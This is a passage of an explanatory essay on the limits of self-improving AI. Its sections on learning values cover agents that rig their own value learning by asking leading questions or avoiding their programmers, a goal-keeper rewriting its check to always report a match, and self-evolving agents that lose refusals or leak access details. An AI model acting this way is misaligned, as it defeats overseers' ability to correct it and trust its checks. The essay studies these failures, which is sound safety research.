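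The designers could add an axiom stating that the complexity of this string is above 999,000 bits. That wouldn't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because the axiom has to include the string, which raises the complexity of the theory to about a million bits.

An agent can still prove that one goal has nearly as much content as another without measuring either. If it finds a 200-bit program that turns the new goal back into the old one, then

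K(old goal) ≤ K(new goal) + 200 + O(1).

This shows that the rewrite lost at most a few hundred bits, plus a constant. But it doesn't show that the goal is the same, because an inverted string passes the test easily.

The collector can much more simply compare the old and new goal strings cell by cell, which takes a million comparisons. If they match, no goal content has been lost, whatever the string's complexity. The collector also needs to know that the new program uses the string in the same way, so it should look for a proof that the old and new programs always choose the same actions. No general method can decide whether two programs match in this way for every pair, but the collector can make only the rewrites for which it finds a proof.

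Such a proof also avoids the problem with Löb's theorem, provided that the collector has to prove only that the new program is as good as the old one, and not that either is safe. The drawback is that a new program that always makes the same choices as the old one can be faster or smaller, but it can't make better decisions.

### Testing whether a rewrite is an improvement

To improve its decisions, an agent needs a way to recognise better ones. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that always either accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

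Their proof builds a program that defeats any given gate. The current program answers some question wrongly. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it to check whether the gate would accept the replacement. It then gives the wrong answer if the gate would accept it and the right answer if the gate would reject it, so the gate makes a mistake either way. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible flips and take the more likely verdict.

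A gate that accepts a rewrite only if it is proved to be an improvement, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad one if its axioms are sound. Moser and colleagues show that it must also reject infinitely many good ones. Accepting some improvements would require a proof that the old program will run forever without answering, and no sound proof system can prove this of every program that never answers.

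In practice, developers test programs under a time limit. A gate that scores a fixed number of proposals by what each does within the limit can find an improvement in that score whenever one of them offers it. The program that defeated the general gate fails against this one because it can't finish running a copy of the gate within the limit.

But a rewrite that raises the test score can make the agent worse. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but none within the test's time limit, so it scores 0. The first rewrite makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. Its score rises to 1, although it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such rewrites, all of which pass the gate, the agent scores 5 but can no longer solve the other five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

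All these checks assume that the standard stays the same while the agent changes. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that some part of a system, or something outside it, must stay fixed if anyone is to identify the later system as the same one. In the Gödel machine, the standard of proof is the fixed part. Without a fixed part, a rewrite that changes an agent's test for telling things apart will generally also change the agent's description of itself, if that description is built from the test. Perrier shows this using an algebra in which the order of operations matters.

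For example, the collector might rewrite its comparison routine to always report a match, and every new goal would then pass. Anyone outside who had kept a copy of the original string could still detect the change with the fixed readout g.

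## Language models trained on their own output

A language model that writes its own training data is a more realistic candidate for a closed system than the collector. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, apply the data-processing inequality to groups of such models. They argue that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself without outside input and stay as safe as it was at the start. In their subtitle, they say that "anthropic safety" always vanishes in such societies, where "anthropic" means human and doesn't refer to the company.

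### From missing samples to lost safety

The proof treats each agent as a probability distribution over all possible texts. The safety standard, π*, is the distribution that gives how often an ideally safe system would produce each text. Nobody can write π* down, but nearly all its probability falls on a set S of acceptable texts. In each round, the system draws N texts from the agents' combined output, perhaps after filtering it by some internal rule. Every agent then retrains to make those N texts as likely as possible.

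The data-processing inequality implies that no later generation contains more information about π* than the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that this information "inevitably decays". But the inequality allows the information to stay the same forever, so their conclusion needs two further steps.

In the sampling step, if the agents produce some kind of text with probability p, the chance that none of the N samples contains it is (1 − p)^N. Suppose N is 1,000 and the text is a warning about a dangerous combination of medicines. If one output in 100 contains the warning, it will almost always appear in the samples. If one in 1,000 contains it, it will be absent from the samples 37 per cent of the time, and if one in 10,000 does, 90 per cent of the time.

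The other step is an assumption. Let A be a set of texts, and suppose that nothing similar to A appears in a round's training data. Wang and colleagues assume that, on average,

P_{t+1}(A) ≤ (1 − η)·P_t(A) + r_N,

where η is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1 and r_N is an error term. If η is 0.1 and the error term is negligible, a behaviour that the samples miss 50 times in a row keeps at most about 0.5 per cent of its original probability.

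The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which is doubtful for neural networks. Training on careful answers about common medicines might well make careful warnings about rare ones more likely. The experiments on emergent misalignment also showed that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data never mentions, so behaviour missing from the data doesn't simply fade.

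The formal result is weaker than the title suggests. It says that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety if training reaches a stage where parts of S have become rare enough for the samples to miss. The measure of safety is also a strange one. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agents' distribution from π*,

D(π* ‖ P) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z)/P(z)],

summed over all texts z. This grows whenever the agents rarely produce something that π* makes common. Agents that answered every question with the same polite refusal would never say anything harmful, yet their divergence would be infinite. An increase in divergence can therefore mean that the agents have become dangerous or merely that they have become repetitive.

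Wang and colleagues also appeal to the second law of thermodynamics, describing safety as a low-entropy state that decays without energy from outside. Their proof doesn't use the second law, and their isolation condition cuts off information rather than energy. One failure they describe, an agent posting the same reply over and over, is also a state of very low entropy.

### Copying a copy

Imitation and sampling have different effects, and Zenil and colleagues separate them with exact calculations. Suppose a successor R trains on an unlimited supply of text from its predecessor Q. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

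H(Q) + D(Q ‖ R).

The entropy H(Q) doesn't depend on the successor R, and the divergence is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, neither improved nor degraded.

With a limited supply, the copy is imperfect. In the toy model, a system chooses among a fixed list of answers, and answer i has probability q_i. Each round draws N answers and uses their observed frequencies as the next round's probabilities. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by

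V = 1 − Σ q_i²,

which is the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. On average, each round removes 1/N of whatever diversity is left:

E[V_next] = (1 − 1/N)·V.

With N = 100 samples per round, about 37 per cent of the diversity remains on average after 100 rounds, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. A system that starts with ten equally likely answers has a diversity of V = 0.9, which falls to an average of 0.33. With 10,000 samples per round, 99 per cent of the diversity would remain after 100 rounds. But for any fixed N, the system eventually produces only one answer.

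This is a simple case of *model collapse*, the degeneration that can occur when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Real neural networks don't update by copying frequencies, and in the research that Zenil and colleagues review, the outcome depends on the training procedure. Rare outputs can disappear when new synthetic data replaces the old data, but keeping the old data and adding to it can prevent this loss.

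The toy model doesn't make harmful answers more likely on average. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent may disappear from the next sample, but if it appears, its share may rise. These effects cancel, so each answer's average probability stays the same. If 95 per cent of the initial probability is on safe answers, there is a 95 per cent chance that the last surviving answer is safe. Sampling is as likely to eliminate a rare harmful behaviour as an equally rare safe one. Safety falls on average only if something else, such as a reward for completing tasks, favours unsafe behaviour.

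### The 20-round experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their prediction on two systems of agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. In the first, a questioner wrote problems, a solver learned from them by reinforcement learning, and the solver's results helped train the questioner. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory.

Each system ran for 20 rounds, and its agents were tested in two ways during the run. One test used 50 harmful requests with an automated *jailbreak*, an attack that searches for extra text that will make a model comply. The other was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

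Under reinforcement learning, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attacks succeeded more often, and the agents became less truthful. The agents with memory lost their resistance to jailbreaks more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster.

These results point in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence for the theory. The starting score was 3.6, so the attacks were already producing quite harmful answers before the agents had evolved. The sample is also small. If the scores for individual requests have a standard deviation of 1.5, each average over 50 requests has a standard error of about 0.2, so a rise of 0.5 isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues describe no error bars and no control agents that didn't evolve, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would have moved anyway. The steady rise over many rounds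 is somewhat reassuring, though successive rounds aren't independent.

The systems also differ from the one in the proof. The reinforcement-learning system follows the method in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), and the memory system follows the one in *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). As published, both methods use an external search engine, and EvolveR also rewards answers that match a supplied answer key. If the versions in the experiment kept these features, they weren't closed.

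Both published methods also train agents with rewards, whereas the agents in the proof imitate a sample of texts. A reward for correct answers does not encourage an agent to refuse harmful requests. The decline could therefore come from the rewards, even if no rare safe behaviour disappeared from the data.

### Whether Moltbook was closed

Wang and colleagues take their other evidence from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They call it a closed ecosystem and describe agents that joined an invented lobster religion, "Crustafarianism", and cheered a call for AI autonomy. In another thread, agents added details to a plan for destroying civilisation.

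People had a large part in what happened on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. Agents on the forum normally wake up on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, and a person disrupts that schedule by telling an agent to post immediately. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were regular enough to look autonomous, and 54.8 per cent were irregular enough to suggest human influence. The rest were unclear.

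Irregular posting could have other causes, but a 44-hour shutdown provided a check. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and the irregular accounts returned first, as expected if people were actively running them.

Li traced the first post about Crustafarianism to an account that posted irregularly. The call for AI autonomy came from WinWard, one of four accounts that together wrote about a third of all comments. Li links the four to a human-run bot farm because their comments on the same post typically came 12 seconds apart. Even agents that posted on schedule followed files in which people had specified the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).

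Moltbook was therefore not closed. Its threads can't show what happens to agents without human input, though they may show how agents influence one another.

### Other agents that change themselves

Better evidence of a decline comes from agents that train on problems they set themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

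In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) found a similar pattern with three small models and two self-training methods, including Absolute Zero. The models initially refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. After 500 steps they refused about 70 to 75 per cent, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

A model can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and store the strategies it learned. Afterwards, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 per cent. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 per cent.

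Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, saw the same effect in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. They also checked whether longer prompts were to blame, by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that succeeded for two of the models:

| Model | Before | With memories | With equally long instructions |
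|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible. Zhao and colleagues found that the memories mostly recorded how to get a task done, not when to refuse one. Adding memories of past refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused harmless requests more often.

The weights hadn't changed, so they still contained everything the model had learned about refusing, and deleting the memories would have restored the original agent. A loss of information therefore can't explain these results. As with the library agent's pointer, a short addition changed how the system used what it already contained.

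*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison, pairing each self-evolving assistant with an identical copy that couldn't update itself. One assistant adopted a rule that had helped with an earlier task and later disclosed access details that the recipient didn't need, while its non-evolving copy kept them private. The evolving assistants usually completed more tasks, but they also had safety failures that their copies avoided. Das and colleagues searched for sequences of tasks that would produce such failures, so their results show that self-updates can cause harm but not how often they do.

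### Where safety held or improved

Repeated self-improvement doesn't always make a model less truthful or less safe. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, the base model Wang and colleagues also used, revise its answers for up to 20 cycles. The process stopped early if the answers drifted too far or broke certain rules. On 63 TruthfulQA questions, the average score rose from 0.678 to 0.704. This is an easier case than retraining because the model's weights didn't change. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of tasks that settled within the limit as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent.

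Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) give a stronger counterexample in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with automatically checkable answers. The training objective penalizes moving away from the original model. Safety stayed the same or improved across five sets of harmful prompts.

In their theory, average safety doesn't change if the successful approaches to a question are neither more nor less safe than the others. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the original probability of each approach r by exp(g(r)/β), where g(r) is the probability that r succeeds and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

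Suppose instead that half of the model's answers come from an approach that always succeeds but is safe only 90 per cent of the time, and the other half from one that always fails but is always safe. Before training, 95 per cent of the answers are safe. Training reduces this to about 92.7 per cent with β = 1, and to almost exactly 90 per cent with β = 0.1. Safety falls because the reward favours the less safe approach, although the penalty limits how far it falls.

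People supplied the problems these models trained on, so the models weren't closed systems either. The studies also used different models, rewards and safety tests, and they don't establish why safety fell in some cases and held in others. They do show that self-improvement doesn't always erode safety.

### What a stored original or fixed rules would prevent

A closed system can keep a copy of its original model, because the copy is part of the seed. The proof by Wang and colleagues leaves this possibility out by including only the agents' current weights, Θ_t, in the system's state. If the state also contains the original weights, Θ_0, a short derivation gives

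I(π*; Θ_0, Θ_t) = I(π*; Θ_0)

at every step. The two sets of weights together can't contain less information about the safety standard than the original alone, and the data-processing inequality says they can't contain more. The information therefore never decays.

If the system also trains on the stored model's output, it can avoid collapse. Suppose that in the toy model with N = 100, each sample has a fixed chance of coming from the stored original instead of the current version. Extending the calculation by Zenil and colleagues gives the average diversity after many rounds, as a share of the starting level:

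| Chance that a sample comes from the original | Diversity that remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% |

Even one sample per round from the original, on average, preserves about two-thirds of the diversity indefinitely.

Some of the remedies that Wang and colleagues suggest would also work in a closed system. They propose regularly comparing the agents with the original model and rolling back changes that go too far. They also propose a filter with fixed safety rules, which they describe as external, but the rules could be in the seed from the start. Their impossibility claim therefore covers only closed systems without safeguards of this kind.

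Their own model allows such a filter, because the system may select its training texts by an internal rule. If the filter rejected every text outside S, the training data would stay completely safe and could depart from π* only by losing variety. But the filter would need a description of S. A list of forbidden words is short but would miss most harmful advice. A full description of what people consider acceptable might be very long, and a closed system couldn't work out any part its designers had left out.

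Liu and colleagues identified the features of a model's internal activity that cause it to refuse harmful requests, which were less than 2 per cent of all its features. They stored the original activity of these features and penalised changes to it during self-training, while leaving the other features free to change. This preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability. They also proved that if the penalty term stays below ε, the average refusal rate changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will keep the penalty term that small.

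A fixed judge can improve safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that learned both to write attacks and to resist them, while a separate safety classifier scored the results. This reduced successful attacks by up to 95 per cent in models that had already had safety training. The classifier contains information about what counts as harmful, so including it in the seed would let a closed system learn to apply that information more reliably. The system would also keep the classifier's mistakes, and a model trained against the classifier for long enough might learn to exploit them.

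Comparing a model with its original version reveals a change in behaviour only if the comparison covers the situations where the behaviour changed. Dr. Zero and EvolveR both penalise drift from a reference model, but they measure it on the training material. A model could answer those questions in nearly the same style while becoming more willing to help with a cyberattack. Testing both versions on a stored set of harmful requests would detect this change if the set included requests for that kind of help.

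Comparing a model with the original also can't show whether a change is an improvement. Suppose the original refuses to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and a later version gives the correct figure. A system that rolls back every difference will undo this change along with the dangerous ones. To keep it, the system needs a test that distinguishes helpful answers from harmful ones, which the original model may not provide.

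## What outside input changes

A sealed agent would be useful to few people. A language model agent reads web pages, messages from users and the results of its own commands. Its developers retrain it, patch it and change its instructions, and its hardware occasionally produces errors. If the limits hold only for systems that nothing outside can affect, they may not apply to any system that people deploy.

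This objection holds for the limit on goal content, which contact with the world can remove within seconds. It is much weaker against the limit on learning about a particular target, because input unrelated to the target doesn't help, however much there is.

### The bound for an open system

Let x_i be whatever reaches the system from outside at step i, with an empty entry if nothing does. The update rule now acts on the state and the input together, so s_i = F(s_{i−1}, x_i). To recompute the state at step t, someone needs the seed, the step number and a record of the inputs. With F fixed, this short derivation gives

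K(s_t) ≤ K(s_0) + K(x_1…x_t) + K(t) + O(1).

The bound on the goal is the same with K(g) added. Edits and hardware faults go into the record along with sensor readings.

The new term can stay small even when a lot of data arrives. A camera that sends the same black frame for a year adds almost nothing, because a short program can print the whole recording. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program. If someone makes a few million random changes from outside, the complexity rises sharply, because an exact description has to list them. If the changes follow a short rule, the description can include the rule instead of the list.

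Real sensors produce plenty of data that no program can compress, much of it noise. Suppose the collector has a camera that delivers a million incompressible bits a second. The collector has a million goal cells, so after about one second of input the bound no longer excludes any goal string. The collector might still never change its goal, for example if it uses the camera only to check its battery light.

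Counting possible futures gives the same result. A deterministic closed collector has one future from a given seed. With 20 bits of input it can have about a million, and with a million bits it could have a different future for every possible goal.

### How little contact is enough

Very small leaks of outside input can supply enough bits to specify a new goal, so the limits may not hold for a system that is almost completely sealed.

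A stray particle that flips one memory cell is an example of outside input. Describing the fault takes about 20 bits to identify the cell among a million and about 40 bits to identify the time step among a trillion. If the particle hits the library agent's pointer, the agent switches to another of its stored goals.

An external clock can have the same effect. The last six digits of a clock that counts microseconds hold about 20 bits, enough to pick out any goal in the library. Even if the agent reads the clock only to time two rewrites and keep the faster one, the result can affect everything it does afterwards.

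A person can also supply information by choosing when to stop the run. A counter agent with 20 goal cells that adopts a new goal every second goes through all 1,048,576 possible goals in about 12 days. Someone who knows which goal they want can wait for it and switch the machine off at that second, and their timing supplies 20 bits. Developers do something similar when they train 1,000 versions of a system and keep the one they like best, which supplies about 10 bits.

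Reversing a goal takes about one bit of information, and choosing another goal that the agent already knows about takes a few dozen, so leaks of this size can specify a complete replacement. Better sealing would not rule out these changes, because even a closed system can make them.

However, a leak large enough to describe a change won't necessarily cause it. Most random faults in a large memory hit something unimportant, and stored copies can repair many of the others. An attacker who knows where the pointer is and can choose which cell to flip is much more dangerous than a stray particle, although the faults they cause may take equally few bits to describe.

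### Agent and environment as one closed system

One reply to the objection is to expand the system to include the camera, the designers and the rest of the universe, so that nothing is left outside it. If the laws of physics and the state of the early universe have short descriptions, the closed bound then limits the complexity of the whole universe today. An agent inside the universe might seem to be bound by the same limit.

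It needn't, because a part can be more complex than the whole. *Complexity and Intelligence* guesses that 500 bits might describe the entire history of the universe, but describing the Earth alone would take far more. A program that prints only the Earth needs the laws of physics and also directions to this one planet. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between giving directions to a city and giving directions to one grain of sand on one of its beaches. In general,

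K(part) ≤ K(whole) + K(address) + O(1),

and the address can be as long as a direct description of the part.

Whole numbers are the simplest example of this. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) points out that a trivial program can generate all of them, so the complete set is less complex than a typical member. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) joins the whole numbers in binary into one endless string, 11011100101110111 and so on. Like the Library of Babel, the string contains the designer's notebook, but directions to it are generally as long as the notebook itself.

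The address of something in our universe might be much shorter than that. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out the Earth from the Sun's planets and 33 to pick out one person from 7 billion, for a total of about 111 bits. If physics were deterministic and had a single, simply described history, a few hundred more bits might locate the notebook in that person's desk. The notebook would then have a short description, though nobody could find that description in practice, and the reply would succeed.

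But this estimate leaves out random noise, which Hutter counts as a separate part of a complete description. Quantum events appear to produce a great deal of it. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, considers the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. Suppose an experimenter measures n atoms, each equally likely to have its spin up or down. The state that contains all possible results has a short description, but a typical branch takes about n bits to specify. Small quantum differences can also grow, so that the Earth forms a metre further north in one branch than in another.

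On this interpretation, an address has to specify a branch, so Yudkowsky expects that finding the Earth would take about as many bits as listing the positions of all its atoms. If only one outcome occurs, the universe in effect produces random results as it runs, and the bound also has to include the bits needed to record them.

Even if the reply succeeded, it would be of little use to the designers. A system that includes them also includes everything that led to their values, so the bound would no longer distinguish information they gave the agent from information they withheld.

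### Input has to be about the target

The limit on learning a target survives in a modified form. Let X be all the input that a deterministic agent has received by step t. Its goal is a function of the seed and X, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(h; G_t) ≤ I(h; s_0, X).

The goal can therefore contain no more information about the target than the seed and the input contain together. If the collector spends an hour watching the sea, it receives 3.6 billion bits but learns nothing about the notebook. If its seed has no information about the notebook, it will get 500,000 numbers right on average. If the designer instead spends the hour answering one yes-or-no question a second about the marks, the collector receives only 3,600 bits, but its average rises to 501,800. At that rate, it could learn the entire notebook in less than 12 days.

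Sometimes two strings provide information only when combined. Suppose the designers flip a coin for each of the million marks, invert the mark if the coin lands heads, and store the result in the seed. They keep the record of the flips. Neither the stored string nor the record alone contains any information about the notebook, but if the designers later send the record, the collector can recover every mark.

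An agent can use outside input, whether a detailed record or a simple answer, only if something in its seed specifies how. When the designer says "yes" to the number 12, a rule has to connect that word with the points for 12. A rule that treated "yes" as a warning to avoid the number would extract exactly as much information from the answers, but the collector would end up with the inverse of the notebook. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the general point that learning from an observation requires an earlier assumption about what the observation means. If an agent changes how it learns because of something it sees, an earlier rule must have required that change.

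An agent would still need such a rule however long it watched people, because behaviour alone doesn't determine what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* applies an earlier theorem to show that even an observer that already knows what a person would do in every situation can have high regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever policy the observer chooses, some reward function that fits the evidence gives that policy at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

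The authors note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must share some assumptions about one another. An AI system trained on human writing may well learn descriptions of those assumptions, but it would still need a reason to apply them to its own goal.

An engineer can directly overwrite the goal cells even if the program has no rule for learning from engineers, because the update rule determines what happens when someone writes to memory.

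If an agent learns from people, its seed can contain much less. Instead of storing a million marks, the designers can store an instruction to find out what the marks are and adopt them. That instruction might be short, but an error in it could affect everything the agent learns afterwards.

### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its values while acting on provisional ones may have a reason to interfere with the learning. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that a capable agent can often predict how people will answer its questions. It could ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or avoid a subject.

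In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value baking cakes or causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Each cake or death is worth one point if it is the right thing to value. If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because the expected value is 1.5 points for the deaths and 0.5 for the cake.

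| How the agent values asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, undecided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, if it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent expects to bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. By its present values these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 points, an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. In the second row, judging the outcomes by its later values removes this problem. But in the third row, the agent knows that asking will leave it with the less productive goal, so it chooses to stay undecided and causes the deaths.

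Armstrong proposes a condition to prevent this, called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate goal u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now.

Under this condition, an agent that knows the programmers will say "cake" must already value only cake. It can still learn from a question whose answer it can't predict, because the effects of the possible answers on its values cancel out on average.

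The condition has a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects to hear that the harder option is the right one. The probabilities of cake and death both stay at a half, so the condition holds, but the agent still has a reason to avoid hearing this. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as that cake is the easier option. He doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this stronger requirement.

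As an alternative, he describes an agent that receives compensation whenever its values change. The compensation exactly cancels the gain or loss the agent would otherwise expect from the change, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent it. But the agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

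*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and will accept whatever answer it gets. Being a banker is worth 10 points to someone who wants to be a banker, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this kind of learning process *riggable*, meaning that the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with.

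A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. In a small grid simulation, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". Because not asking left its goal formally undecided, it avoided them and went straight for the banker's money. It calculated its score as 4.9 points, but its score under the correct goal was −0.1.

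A process that isn't riggable can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that makes it want the other side to win. The agent is still equally likely to want White or Black to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will take the action, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

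A stronger property, called *uninfluenceable*, rules this out. It requires the right goal to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect, so that learning means discovering those facts. For instance, if both parents always agree, it makes no difference who the child asks.

Many processes can be given this property by making the goal depend on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent is told to follow whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can easily rig this by writing in the envelope itself. It can't rig the goal if it is told instead to follow what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, because nothing it writes can change what that goal would have been.

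Preventing rigging can conflict with the wish to correct an agent after deployment. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this problem, but its designers have to get much more right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

Steering also reduces what the agent learns about its target. If the collector can make the designer answer "yes" to any question, a "yes" contains no information about the notebook. The channel may carry as many answers as before, but they now reflect what the collector wanted to hear.

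### How much correction is enough

An agent that accepts honest corrections may receive fewer of them as it becomes more independent. A model doesn't always degenerate as the share of outside data in its training approaches zero. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) originally argued that it must, but a revised version of the paper gives a simple counterexample.

Let P be a fixed distribution of outside examples, such as answers written by people, and let Q_t be the distribution of the model's own answers after t rounds of training. Each new version learns from a mixture of the two:

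Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t,

where α_t is the outside share. If the new version learns the mixture exactly, each round multiplies the remaining difference from P by 1 − α_t.

Suppose α_t = 1/(t+2), so the outside share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the initial error is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1).

The outside share and the error both approach zero. If α_t is 1/(t+2)² instead, the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on. The fraction of the original error that remains after t steps is then (t+2)/(2(t+1)), which never falls below a half.

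| Rounds | Error left with share 1/(t+2) | Error left with share 1/(t+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

For example, suppose a certain harmful request is always refused in the outside examples, but the model initially refuses it 60 per cent of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. With the first schedule, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points after 99 rounds, while with the second it never falls below 20.

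If no round uses outside data alone, the error disappears only when the sum of the outside data's shares over all rounds grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does this, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

Real training uses a finite number of samples, which adds the kind of random errors that reduce a model's variety when it trains in isolation. Zenil shows that the correction still works if the expected number of outside samples per round also grows without limit. With the first schedule, (t+2)² samples per round are enough, and the number from outside keeps rising as their share falls towards zero. When that share reaches 1 per cent, a round uses 10,000 samples, of which about 100 come from outside.

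The calculation assumes that P never changes and that it represents what the designers want. If the examples come from people with different values, the same process will steadily remove the designers' values. Genuine outside data can also repeat what the model has already learned without correcting its errors. A proof checker, however, can correct a model without supplying any examples, so the outside share of the training data doesn't fully measure how much correction the model receives.

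### When new content has to keep arriving

The mixing model needs repeated correction towards a fixed target. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, set a different requirement for what they call open-ended intelligence. Their ideal system keeps building new versions of its language and axioms. Each version must contain at least c bits, beyond a small logarithmic allowance, that no short program could compute from all the earlier versions.

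If H_n is the complete history up to version n, this assumption gives

K(H_n) ≥ K(H_0) + cn.

But a fixed closed system can produce only a history that satisfies

K(H_n) ≤ K(system) + 2 log n + O(1),

where K(system) covers its transition rule and initial state. The first quantity grows in proportion to n and the second only logarithmically, so no such system can meet the requirement forever. Constants aside, a system with a million-bit description could supply one new bit per version for only about the first million versions. The authors show that the contradiction remains even if the new bits arrive irregularly, as long as their average rate stays above zero.

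The paper lists four changes that could avoid the limit: changes to the system's language, its transition rules, its description of itself, or the outside information available to it. The first three don't help a closed system on their own, because its fixed update rule already covers any change the system computes for itself. To avoid the limit, the system therefore needs outside information or internal coin flips. The theorem excludes coin flips by assuming a computable transition rule.

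Hegelich and colleagues look to groups of agents for the missing information. One agent's discoveries can be new to another, especially if the two pay attention to different parts of the world. But they recognise that connecting a finite number of closed agents produces a larger closed system, which is subject to the same bound. They add a shared memory with no fixed size limit, so that the group need not eventually repeat itself. This removes the limit set by the number of possible states, but not the limit on description length. To keep gaining bits at a steady rate, the group needs information from its environment.

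The requirement concerns novelty, so it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A system could meet it by adding randomly chosen axioms, as long as they didn't contradict one another. The paper also argues that a system should be able to revise its own purposes, because any fixed purpose eventually stops leading to new distinctions. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of open-ended discovery, but it conflicts with preserving a particular goal. Once the collector has learned all million marks in the notebook, it can keep learning about the world, but any further change to its goal string will be a mistake.
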